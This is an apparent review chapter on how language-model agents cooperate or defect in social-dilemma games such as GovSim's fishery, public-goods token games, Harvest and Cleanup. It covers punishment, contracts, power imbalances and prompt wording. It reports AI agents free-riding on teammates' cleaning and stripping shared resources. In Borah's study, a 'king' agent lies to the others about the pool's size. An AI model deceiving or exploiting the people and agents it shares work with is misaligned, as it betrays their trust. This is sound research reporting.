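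A preference for rewards is not necessarily a weakness. *Statistical physics of crime* (2014) reports that most earlier research on public-goods games favoured peer punishment, but that evidence was growing that rewards can work as well and leave people with higher total earnings. It also identifies antisocial punishment, in which people punish cooperators, as a risk. GPT-4o agents had high earnings in the token game with hardly any punishment, which fits the evidence on rewards.

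### The greedy fisherman

Rewards and goodwill are less useful against an agent that does not intend to cooperate. Piatti and colleagues tested this in GovSim by adding a greedy newcomer, and the survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. Over 15 runs, that would be a drop from eight surviving groups to five, which could easily happen by chance.

The GovSim agents rarely spoke of punishment, but they could only fish and talk, so they had few ways to carry out a threat. They could object to a large catch or take more themselves, which would hurt everyone. Their rare mentions of punishment are therefore weaker evidence of a reluctance to punish than the choices of agents that had an option to punish and seldom used it.

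*Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026) reports a faster collapse, in which one adversarial agent, such as a greedy outsider, emptied a fishery's lake within two or three rounds. Social pressure generally did not prevent this, although groups running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly restrained the outsider by talking to it. A majority vote that immediately returned the offender's catch to the lake improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight runs each.

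Returning the outsider's catch immediately worked better than returning it after a delay or ejecting the outsider. GovSim's doubling rule may explain why. Suppose a full lake holds 100 tons, four agents take 10 tons each and an outsider takes 50. That leaves 10 tons, which will double to 20 by the next month.

| Response | Stock at the start of the next month |
|---|---|
| None | 20 tons |
| Eject the outsider | 20 tons |
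| Return its catch after the fish have bred | 70 tons |
| Return its catch at once | 100 tons |

Ejecting the outsider prevents its next large catch but does not replace the fish already taken. The four remaining agents would have to stop fishing for three months for the fish stock to recover fully. If the outsider had taken 60 tons, no fish would be left to breed, and ejecting it would achieve nothing.

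Temporarily removing rivals helped the reinforcement learners in the original Harvest game because agents take one apple at a time, so a time-out stops a rival before it does much damage. In the fishery, one agent could do most of the damage in a single move. Exclusion is therefore likely to work better against slow overuse than against a sudden grab.

The two games also give agents different reasons to enforce. A learner that shoots a rival can eat the apples the rival would have taken, whereas returning fish to the lake benefits everyone equally. The agents sharing the lake vote on enforcement, though, so none of them has to confront the offender alone.

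### Contracts, mediators and reputation

Tewolde and colleagues made the broadest comparison of ways to sustain cooperation among language agents. They tested six models in four social dilemmas, including a three-player public-goods game, and told every agent to maximise its own points. This instruction makes the agents more like selfish reinforcement learners than the agents in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study, where the prompt stated no goal.

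With nothing to support cooperation, the newer models defected almost every time, including those that did not use extended reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and in the public-goods game it free-rode in about 80 per cent of its choices. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round and can see the last three rounds.
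- **Reputation.** Each player meets new partners every round and sees how they behaved before. In a fuller version, it also sees how those partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. Its plan is public, and its choice can depend on how many players have delegated to it.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments to one another that depend on what each one does.

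For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design and the group voted on which to use. The table shows how far each mechanism moved the group from universal defection (0 per cent) towards universal cooperation (100 per cent). The last column gives the result after 1,000 steps of a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Average across all match-ups | After selection |
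|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Contracts | 80% | 99.9% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, simple version | 32% | – |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | – |

A contract changes the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a defector facing a cooperator earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Suppose both players sign a contract that requires a lone defector to give its partner 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Each player therefore earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does.

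The program makes the payment automatically, so no agent has to decide whether punishing is worthwhile. A mediator can work similarly if it cooperates when every agent delegates to it and defects otherwise. The most successful mechanisms were therefore those that removed the second-order dilemma. Contracts also often need only one good proposal to benefit the whole group, including agents that could not have designed it.

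With repetition and reputation, the players have to enforce cooperation themselves, usually by defecting against a partner that defected before. With reputation, an agent that defects to punish a free-rider may look like a free-rider to its next partner. Groups with the fuller history cooperated less, even though it should help partners recognize punishment by showing whom the agent was facing at the time. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have made the models less willing to cooperate overall.

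With reputation, the models defected in 80 to 100 per cent of their choices against partners that had defected in the previous round. Agents were reluctant to punish in the token game, but there they lost tokens by punishing, whereas here defecting earned them more in that round. Language agents may therefore be willing to hurt an offender when they gain from it. The evidence is not conclusive, because an agent acting only to gain points would also have defected.

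When contracts, mediation or repetition were in place, cooperative behaviour earned more, so selection favoured it. Willis and colleagues found the opposite effect, with imitation of high earners nearly eliminating contributions in large groups. Without any of these mechanisms, selection removed the little cooperation there was.

The comparison by Tewolde and colleagues covers games with only two or three players and does not include costly punishment by peers or exclusion, so it cannot show how either would rank against contracts. It also has no direct counterpart among reinforcement learners. Tewolde and colleagues point out that researchers have to build a learner for one particular mechanism, whereas the same language agent can read the rules of any mechanism. They cite Haupt and colleagues (2024), who found that formal contracts also eased social dilemmas among reinforcement learners,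 so the two kinds of agent agree on contracts at least in outcome.

### When one agent has more power

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, examined what happens when one language agent has more power than the rest and the others cannot restrain it. Four agents running on the same model share a pool of $120, which doubles after each round up to that limit. The game lasts at most 12 rounds, and the agents cannot talk to or punish one another.

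An agent earns 1 point for every $3 it takes, and every agent earns 0.25 points for each dollar left in the pool. An agent that takes $3 therefore gains a net 0.25 points that round, while the other three lose 0.75 each. Because agents also earn points from what they leave, this game rewards restraint more directly than GovSim.

Borah compared four arrangements. In the equal version, all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In the second, one agent is a boss, who has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, one agent is a king, who also chooses last but can take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool at the start of each round and can lie about it.

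The table shows the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds for six of the eleven models, with five runs per version.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

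Across all eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5 per cent lower with a boss than with equal agents, 72.7 per cent lower with a king and 87.3 per cent lower with a king who could lie. Payoffs were also 4.3, 14.6 and 28.6 per cent less equal, respectively.

Poor arithmetic does not explain the collapses. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, yet its groups with a king lasted only one or two rounds. In another test, o4-mini spotted every false announcement about the size of the pool, but its groups collapsed almost as quickly when the king could lie. Even if the weaker agents knew the king was cheating, they could respond only by changing how much they took.

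Unequal power had a different effect on the resource among reinforcement learners in Harvest. Perolat and colleagues armed only one learner with a beam, and it preserved its territory because it could drive rivals away and later eat whatever it had left to grow. A king can take everything but cannot keep out the other three, who choose first in the next round and can take up to $90 of a full pool. The king therefore has less reason to leave anything for later.

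This difference in incentives may explain why the armed learner conserved its patch while most kings emptied the pool, but it cannot explain why GPT-4o's kings kept the pool going in all five runs in which they could not lie. In one of these runs, the king took little until the final round, when there was no future harvest to protect, and then took a large share.

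## Language agents in the games built for reinforcement learners

Language agents managing a fishery described in words and reinforcement learners collecting apples on a grid play different games, so a difference in their results could come from the game or the agent. Several researchers have since put language agents into Harvest and Cleanup. These experiments are the closest comparison available, because the game stays nearly the same and mainly the kind of agent changes.

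The comparison with reinforcement learners is inexact. Language agents in these experiments read a description of the grid, their instructions usually explain how apples grow, and they get far less practice.

### GPT-4 among the apple trees

*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024) used the version of Harvest in Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent games. Three language agents shared six apple trees and could not talk to one another. GPT-4 chose their actions, and GPT-3.5 did most of the planning and reflecting on past events.

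The models struggled to read the grid as a table of symbols, so the researchers described each nearby object in a sentence with its coordinates. Agents also chose high-level actions, such as going to a position or shooting a named player, instead of individual moves. A hit removed the target from the game for five steps.

Mosquera and colleagues ran ten simulations for each of several personalities. Agents with no assigned personality earned the most, agents told to be selfish earned less, and agents told to be cooperative earned the least. The researchers attribute the cooperative agents' low earnings mainly to their reluctance to shoot, which left them unable to stop a rival from stripping a tree.

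Shooting cannot fully explain why the selfish agents did better than the cooperative agents. Selfish agents that also received a definition of selfishness attacked much less often than those without one, yet they still did better than the cooperative agents.

Poor perception explains some of the overharvesting. Agents moved towards the last apple on a tree about equally often whatever their personality, but this measure includes cases where they could not see that apple. In another test, three agents shared a single tree that was always in view and still used it up, though cooperative agents made it last slightly longer. These agents could see the tree and had read that a bare patch stops producing, so they must have failed to plan ahead or expected the others to take whatever they left.

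Mosquera and colleagues also ran a rare direct contest between the two kinds of agent, with two language agents playing against two reinforcement learners. The learners earned more on average, although in half the simulations at least one language agent beat a learner. The learners fired almost five times as often, sometimes at nothing, and more often took the last apple on a tree. However, the learners' developers had trained them to overharvest and attack, so they do not represent reinforcement learners in general.

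### Knowing what to do but not how

Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, put seven agents running on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, into Cleanup, where the model had to choose every step and turn. The agents fired the cleaning beam in 95.8 per cent of 5,250 decisions but never turned to face the waste, and they collected no apples. The group's score showed a failure to provide the public good, but the cause was poor aim rather than a choice not to clean.

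Mao and Perrault then gave the agents a menu of feasible actions, such as cleaning the waste at a particular spot, and had a program work out the steps. With the menu, untrained agents in Harvest collected about 77 apples per episode but stripped all six patches by about step 200 of 400. The agents therefore still overharvested when they no longer had to work out how to walk and aim.

The researchers also trained the models by reinforcement learning, making them a hybrid of the two kinds of agent. After training, the group collected about 98 apples and kept two or three of the six patches alive to the end. About two agents harvested while the others waited. But every agent received the whole team's reward, so none could gain at another's expense. The result can therefore be compared with those of learners trained on a common reward, but not with those of the selfish learners of 2017.

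### Two familiar games with hidden rules

The fullest comparison is *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026). It extends the *SocialJax* versions of both games with rules that the agents have to discover, so that a model cannot rely on having read about the game.

In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five hues and three shades. Agents must turn dark waste into medium and medium into light before they can clear it. They make tools by picking up two parts in order. Seven of the 16 possible pairs do something useful. The useful pairs and their effects change from episode to episode, giving 57,657,600 possible sets of rules.

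OpenHarvest has apples of five colours that ripen, become overripe and rot. An apple's colour and ripeness determine how many points it gives when eaten and how fast the next one grows. In one episode, a cyan apple was worth 1 point unripe, 0.25 ripe and 0.5 overripe. Regrowth also depends on the number of apples nearby, as in the original game, but a spot whose apple rotted refills on its own.

| | Original Harvest | OpenHarvest |
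|---|---|---|
| Agents | 12 | 5 |
| Length of a game | 1,000 steps | Up to 400 steps |
| Experience | Thousands of episodes | Five trials |
| Regrowth | Agents learn about it only through play | The prompt explains it, without exact rates |
| Effect of the beam | Removes the target for 25 steps | Returns the target to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps |

Guo and colleagues tested eight models in teams of five copies. Each team played three episodes of each game, and each episode had five trials on the same map with the same hidden rules. The agents could not communicate, and the researchers told each one in the prompt that only its own points counted. A program recorded what each agent had found out about the rules. The agent kept notes on how to play, which it condensed into a short list of lessons after each trial.

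This memory let the agents learn without retraining. In the first trial of OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 teams ate their first apple after 157 steps on average. In later trials they needed 47, because they already knew the tools and the map.

### Fewer agents clean the river

For nearly every model, a smaller part of the team did most of the cleaning as the trials went on. Guo and colleagues measured this with the effective number of cleaners:

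$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Here *s* is one agent's share of all the waste tiles the team cleared. If five agents clear equal amounts, the number is 5. If one agent clears 60 per cent and the other four clear 10 per cent each, it is 2.5. The number rose only for Qwen3.5-4B, probably because that model took longer to master the tools.

A falling number can reflect either free-riding or a sensible division of labour, so the researchers compared total cleaning in the second and fifth trials. Teams running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B cleaned about as much in the fifth trial as in the second, and their returns held steady or rose. Teams running on GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned noticeably less and their returns fell, which points to free-riding.

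The measure probably overstates the concentration, because it counts tiles cleared but not tiles lightened. In one GPT-6-Sol trial, an agent saw one teammate lighten four dark tiles, another lighten eleven medium ones and a third clear twelve light ones. All three shared the work, but only the third would count as a cleaner.

The agents' notes show how some of them came to free-ride. After one trial, an agent running on GPT-6-Luna noted that it had eaten 39 apples without firing once. In the same trial, another copy of the model had cleared 49 tiles and eaten nothing. "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting," one agent concluded. Each agent saw only its own score, so it could easily credit a good result to its harvesting and overlook the cleaning that made the apples grow.

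Like the language agents, selfish pairs of reinforcement learners in Cleanup split into one cleaner and one free-rider. The cause may be partly the same, since both kinds of agent were responding to their own rewards. But the language agents settled into these roles within five trials by watching what their teammates did.

### No orchard survives

Every team ate the last apple in OpenHarvest before the trial ended. Most models stripped the orchard early in the first trial and did no better in the fifth. Only Claude Opus 5.5 made the orchard last much longer.

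| Model | Points per agent | Points per apple | Apples eaten at their most valuable stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 72% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 0.69 | 46% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 8.9 | 0.66 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.9 | 0.62 | 37% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 0.63 | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.4 | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 0.61 | 35% |

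Dividing the first column by the second gives about 16 apples per agent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13 or 14 for every other model. Much of Claude's advantage therefore came from eating apples at the right stage, and only part from having more apples to eat. Waiting for the right stage also delays the harvest, which may partly explain why the orchard lasted longer.

Claude's agents, which were all copies of the same model, tried to conserve apples at first. After the first trial, one of them noted that a patch eaten bare had stayed dead and resolved, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." The orchard lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, it died sooner again, as almost all of the agents concluded that holding back was pointless because others would strip the patches anyway. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do."

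What Claude's agents described in their notes is closer to the cause of collapse in the original Harvest than anything in GovSim. Many GovSim groups emptied the lake with their first decision, possibly through a miscalculation. Claude's agents understood regrowth, tried restraint and gave it up when others took what they had spared. The notes may not reveal what produced the agents' choices, but the timing fits this explanation, because the orchard died sooner as the agents turned against restraint in their notes.

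Guo and colleagues checked the incentives by telling some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. In OpenHarvest, an agent earned more by being selfish, no matter how many of its teammates cooperated. In OpenCleanup, an agent earned more by free-riding on four cooperators than by joining them, but it earned more by cooperating when all its teammates were selfish.

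### The beam brings no recovery

In the original Harvest game from 2017, the learners' harvest recovered once they began shooting one another with a beam that temporarily removed the target from play. OpenHarvest gives agents a similar beam, but OpenCleanup does not. A hit in OpenHarvest makes the target lose 3 per cent of a 400-step trial, plus the time needed to walk back, which is comparable to the 2.5 per cent lost in the original.

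Language agents did zap each other. In one GPT-6-Sol team, several agents had fired within the first 40 steps of an episode. But the language agents showed no recovery like the learners', since no model's orchard lasted longer in the later trials than in the second one. A Claude agent in a mixed team singled out the worst offender and then noted, "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it."

Guo and colleagues do not report how often agents fired, so it is unclear whether the agents shot too rarely or shot often without reducing the harvest enough. The agents also had only five trials in which to discover the benefit of shooting, whereas the reinforcement learners of 2017 needed about 1,500 episodes before their harvest began to improve. The OpenHarvest prompt states only that a hit makes the target lose time, not that fewer harvesters would leave more apples to regrow.

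Language agents can deliberately target a particular agent with the beam when they know whom to stop. In one test, Mosquera and colleagues told all three agents that one of them, Pedro, was selfish and a danger to the trees. The other two directed 86 per cent of their attacks at Pedro. In OpenHarvest, agents had to identify overharvesters themselves and could not warn one another.

### One cooperative agent among four others

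Guo and colleagues next formed mixed teams with one agent each from Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, GPT-6-Sol and Qwen3.8-27B. The two games had opposite results.

In OpenCleanup's mixed team, Claude kept cleaning and did a growing share of the work, while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one. But the agents that cleaned least gained the most, and Claude earned far less than it had in the all-Claude team.

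The researchers conclude that one cooperative agent can sustain the public good at its own expense. However, Claude had some help in at least one episode, where its notes describe three teammates lightening waste and one of them also clearing it. The result also doesn't prove that Claude was being generous, because if its teammates were going to clean too little, cleaning may have been the best way to get any apples for itself.

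In OpenHarvest, Claude's return fell to the level of the others, and the orchard ran out about as early as it did for teams of the weaker models. Claude still picked apples at their most valuable stage but stopped leaving any to regrow, writing that "Apples held back mostly go to others."

The difference comes from what one agent can achieve alone. A tile that one agent clears stays clear for a while, and free-riders cannot undo that work by eating apples, but the next agent that walks past can eat any apple that another has spared. Reinforcement learners in *SocialJax* had the same problem, since a single defector could ruin patches that all the cooperators had preserved.

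### One program for every player

A language model can also play these games by writing a program beforehand. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs for ten players in Cleanup and in Gathering, an older apple game. Apples in Gathering return after 25 steps no matter how many the agents eat, so the agents cannot destroy the supply. In this version of Cleanup, an agent loses 1 point each time it uses the cleaning beam.

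Gemini wrote programs to play Cleanup and revised each one three times using feedback on its performance. The first programs earned the group an average of 0.45 points per step. The revised programs earned 1.79 when the feedback was only the average reward, and 2.75 when it also included measures of the group's efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

Gallego explains that the average reward drops when too few or too many agents clean, so the average alone doesn't show which mistake to correct. Low sustainability points to too little cleaning, and low equality to too much. With the extra measures, the model wrote programs that assigned more cleaners as the waste increased. In Gathering, it divided the map into territories according to which agent could reach each spot first, and no agent fired a shot.

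These programs easily beat a group trained by reinforcement learning, which scored −0.16 in Cleanup. But that group was a weak baseline, because it used a simple table of situations instead of a neural network and trained for only 1,000 episodes. The programs could also see the whole map.

In a second study, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 redesign the whole process, including the prompts, the feedback and the ready-made functions available to the model that wrote the programs. In some runs Claude's goal was to maximise the group's total reward, and in others it was to maximise the reward of the worst-off agent. The table shows the results in Cleanup.

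| Program writer | Goal | Group reward per step | Equality | Worst-off agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total reward | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total reward | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

When the goal was total reward, Gemini's ten agents earned an average of 320 points over 1,000 steps, but the worst-off agent lost 211. Some agents had to clean permanently while others ate. Under the other goal, Claude Opus 4.6 added a way of sharing the work in all four runs. In three runs the agents took turns cleaning, and in the fourth they all switched between cleaning and eating together. None of the runs with total reward as the goal included a way of sharing the work.

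Cooperation in these studies does not show that self-interested agents would cooperate. The prompt in the first study included the sentence "All agents will run your exact same code simultaneously," so a change to the program changes what everyone does. In the seven-player token game described earlier, a player who contributes one more token while the others change nothing gets back only about 0.23 tokens. If one program controls all seven players and has each contribute one more token, each gets back 1.6. Contributing is then the best choice even for a program written to maximize only one player's payoff.

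Gallego acknowledges that a shared program turns the dilemma into a problem of coordination and scheduling. The nearest counterpart in reinforcement learning is a group trained on a common reward. Coordination can still be hard, and the unimproved programs often left some agents with heavy losses.

Willis and colleagues restored the conflict of interest by letting players run different programs and copy those that earned more. Besides their public-goods game, they tested a common-pool resource from which each program could take a modest or a large amount. After 2,000 generations, welfare was 91 per cent of the possible range in groups of 4 but only 15 per cent in groups of 64.

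### Teams of identical copies

Running all five players on one model does not remove the dilemma the way a shared program does, because each copy chooses separately, sees a different part of the map and keeps its own notes. Copies can diverge widely, as in a trial where one GPT-6-Luna agent ate 39 apples and another ate none. Claude's copies also competed with one another for apples.

Playing only with its own copies removes some of the danger for a cooperative model, because it never meets a player that is greedy from the start. Claude's results in OpenHarvest looked much better in a team of Claudes than in a mixed team, a difference that could not have been seen in a test with copies alone.

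Being identical can also keep agents from dividing up work. When Mao and Perrault trained seven agents in Cleanup that all shared one set of weights, the group averaged 0.1 apples per episode, because the agents tended to all clean or all eat. With separate weights for each agent, the group averaged 93, and in the run they examined, three agents ate, three cleaned and one hardly moved. Gallego's shared programs avoided the problem by numbering the agents and assigning roles by number.

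Identical teams also make it hard to tell why a model cooperates. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested language agents in a collective-risk game, where a group must contribute enough to avert a possible disaster. Most models gave roughly their fair share at every level of risk, including zero. In a team of copies, a model that follows this fixed rule can look just like one that adjusts its contribution to the risk.

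In mixed groups where every other player gave exactly its fair share, one player that stopped contributing in the last round often made the whole group fail. A group that had been contributing more than it needed to could still succeed. When players copied high earners, the outcome depended on the number of groups. With only one group, the type of player that contributed least spread, and the group succeeded less often. In a larger population randomly mixed into groups, players that gave exactly their fair share spread when the risk was moderate or high, probably because players that gave less were then more often in groups that failed.

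## How far wording and setup decide the outcome

Renaming the apples in Harvest as fish or firewood would not change how its reinforcement learners train, because they receive only an image and a reward. A language agent learns the rules from a story, and the story can affect its choices even when the numbers stay the same. In GovSim, for example, Claude 3 Opus did far better in the pasture scenario than in the river scenario, although both use the same arithmetic.

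Researchers can test how much a language agent's results depend on the setup by rewording its prompt without changing the game. To test this with reinforcement learners, they have to change the game or how the agents train.

### From fish to trash

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues repeated GovSim's fishery with eight of the original models, three runs each. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o again sustained the fishery for twelve months and the other six again failed within two, so the results are repeatable when the text stays the same.

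Curvo and colleagues then rewrote the fishery prompts, replacing the fish with trash, which nobody wants. Five people share a house where trash piles up, and each decides every month how much to take out. Removing it requires time and effort, but if the trash reaches 100 units, the house becomes unlivable. The researchers describe the two scenarios as mathematically equivalent.

The table shows how many of the twelve months each group lasted on average.

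| Model | Fishery | Trash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Five of the eight models that had failed in the fishery now succeeded in every run. Curvo and colleagues link this to loss aversion, the tendency to take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

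A simpler possible explanation is that choosing a large number empties the lake but cleans the house. In the fishery, each of the five GPT-4o-mini agents took exactly 20 tons in every run, which is the whole lake divided by five. Agents that divided the trash in the same way would clear the house every month. A model could therefore fail with fish and succeed with trash without being any more cooperative.

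The new story also turns a common-pool resource into a public good, because a selfish housemate is tempted to do too little, as in Cleanup, whereas a selfish fisherman is tempted to take too much. To isolate the effect of the story, an experimenter could keep the fish and ask each agent how many tons of its share to leave in the lake, so that large numbers would be safe in both scenarios.

The agents' conversations are better evidence that the story itself mattered. In the house, agents discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. In one run, after DeepSeek-V3 agents fell short of an agreed minimum of 15 units each, they lowered it to 12 and planned to take turns removing 5 more, one agent each month. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models learned to take turns from text about people sharing household chores.

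Behaviour also became less steady. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o agents had settled on constant catches in the fishery, but in the house they sometimes suddenly removed much less trash and had to make up for it in later months.

### Japanese instructions and mixed groups

Curvo and colleagues also translated the fishery instructions into Japanese, expecting that a language associated with a more collectivist culture might encourage cooperation. Survival times barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 groups still lasted twelve months and GPT-4o-mini groups still lasted one, while GPT-4o groups lasted eleven instead of twelve.

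The catches changed more. Over the whole game, the average DeepSeek-V3 agent caught 86 tons with Japanese instructions and 119 with English ones, while the average GPT-4o agent caught 87 tons with Japanese instructions and 71 with English ones. Survival does not reflect such differences because a lake can last whether agents take the full sustainable catch or much less. The researchers used machine translation, partly checked by a Japanese speaker, and left the story culturally neutral, so they tested the effect of language more than of culture.

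The mix of models sharing the lake had a much larger effect. Curvo and colleagues combined GPT-4o-mini, which overfished, with models that had fished sustainably. The middle column below is a calculation that assumes each GPT-4o-mini agent takes 20 tons in the first month and every other agent takes 10.

| Group | Stock at the start of month 2 | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 80 tons | 12.0 |
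| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 80 tons | 3.7 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 60 tons | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 40 tons | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 20 tons | 1.3 |

The agents first talk after the first catch, so groups with more overfishers have fewer fish left by then. When a group had only one overfisher, talking to it worked. Curvo and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which DeepSeek-V3 agents questioned a GPT-4o-mini agent's catch of 20 tons, and it agreed to take 10 from then on.

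However, 10 tons each is safe only when the lake is full. With 80 tons, the five agents could safely take 8 each. If they all took 10, the stock would fall to 60 tons, then 20, and the lake would be empty in the fourth month. This may be what went wrong in the groups with four GPT-4-turbo agents, which lasted 3.7 months on average. In the DeepSeek-V3 conversation, one agent reduced its next catch to 6 tons, although the group still took slightly more than the lake could replace that month.

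Some of these groups did better than the mixed team in OpenHarvest, where agents could not talk and there were no announcements of who had taken what.

### A principle or a number?

The best-known change to GovSim's wording adds a one-sentence statement to each agent's memory that "if everyone takes more than" the sustainable limit, the resource will shrink next month. Piatti and colleagues based it on universalization, a way of judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Their formula defines the limit as the group's total, 50 tons for a full lake, but the sentence makes sense only if the limit is each agent's share, 10 tons.

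With this sentence, groups lasted four months longer on average, and each agent collected 29 more units of the resource over the game. The averages cover all the original models except Claude 3 Opus, and leave out two cases where groups had already lasted the full twelve months.

The sentence prompts agents to imagine everyone acting alike, but it also gives them the answer to a calculation that many of them got wrong or failed to use. In *Reproducibility Study*, Silverio and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with recent small open models and confirmed that the sentence helps. After further analysis, they attribute most of the improvement to the number in it. They also tried other kinds of social reasoning, and prompts with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

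Results from Curvo and colleagues, who also tested the sentence, point the same way.

| Model | Months without the sentence | Months with it | Tons per agent without it | Tons per agent with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 71 | 116 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 | 20 | 120 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 23 | 74 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 27 | 51 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30 | 20 |

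GPT-4o agents were already preserving the lake by fishing well below the limit, and the sentence led them to catch much more. They were probably responding to the information about how much was safe to catch, since a moral appeal for restraint would be unlikely to increase their catch. GPT-4o-mini agents each caught exactly 120 tons, or 10 tons a month for twelve months. Llama-2-7B groups still emptied the lake almost at once, despite being told the safe amount.

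Models may need less of this help as they improve. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, tried prompts that expressed universalization more or less abstractly, as well as the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own position. Older models benefited greatly from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied. Yuan and colleagues' most successful prompt fits this pattern because it led a 2026 model to work out a separate share for each agent.

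Van Erven and colleagues found that models trained for reasoning did better in GovSim than general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio and colleagues report that a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, sustained the resource. But in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public-goods game, some reasoning models were the worst free-riders.

If reasoning makes a model follow the payoffs more closely, it could improve results in the fishery game and worsen them in the token game. A year of shared restraint in the fishery earns each agent far more than emptying the lake, while contributing in the token game always lowers the giver's own payoff.

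### A result that survived rewording

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked their findings by changing the payoffs and rewording the game for two models, the generous Llama-3.3-70B and the free-riding o1-mini. The gap between the models remained in every version.

Within that gap, o1-mini's behaviour varied a great deal.

| Version of the game | o1-mini: free-riding | o1-mini: choices of the sanctioning group |
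|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3% | 28.0% |
| Pot multiplied by 1.2 instead of 1.6 | 76.2% | 26.7% |
| Pot multiplied by 2.5 | 90.5% | 12.4% |
| Punishment takes 1 token instead of 3 | 66.7% | 35.2% |
| Punishment costs the giver 3 tokens instead of 1 | 81.9% | 20.0% |
| Endowment of 10 tokens | 51.4% | 50.5% |
| Endowment of 40 tokens | 81.9% | 19.0% |
| Retold as a community project | 45.7% | 28.6% |

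Every row except the original comes from a single game, so chance may explain some of the differences. The endowment rows are also hard to compare with the rest, because the researchers counted any contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. That is half of a 10-token endowment but an eighth of a 40-token one.

In the retold version, agents were members of a community who could "invest" in a shared project. The group with sanctions was called the "Accountable Group" and the other the "Independent Group". o1-mini agents chose the sanctioning group almost exactly as often as before, even though its new name sounded more virtuous. They free-rode less, but the new prompt for choosing a group also mentioned the community's overall success, which the original did not. That hint about what to aim for, rather than the story, may explain the drop.

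Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the models' basic patterns do not depend on the payoffs or wording. Their evidence supports this for the ranking of two very different models, but the exact rate of free-riding clearly depends on the setup.

Rewording may have seemed to matter more in GovSim partly because researchers measure success there by survival. In the fishery, a couple of extra tons per agent each month can turn complete success into complete failure. In the token game, an agent that contributes 2 fewer tokens lowers the group's total by only 1.2 tokens. Comparing catch sizes as well as survival would show more fairly how strongly a prompt affects the agents.

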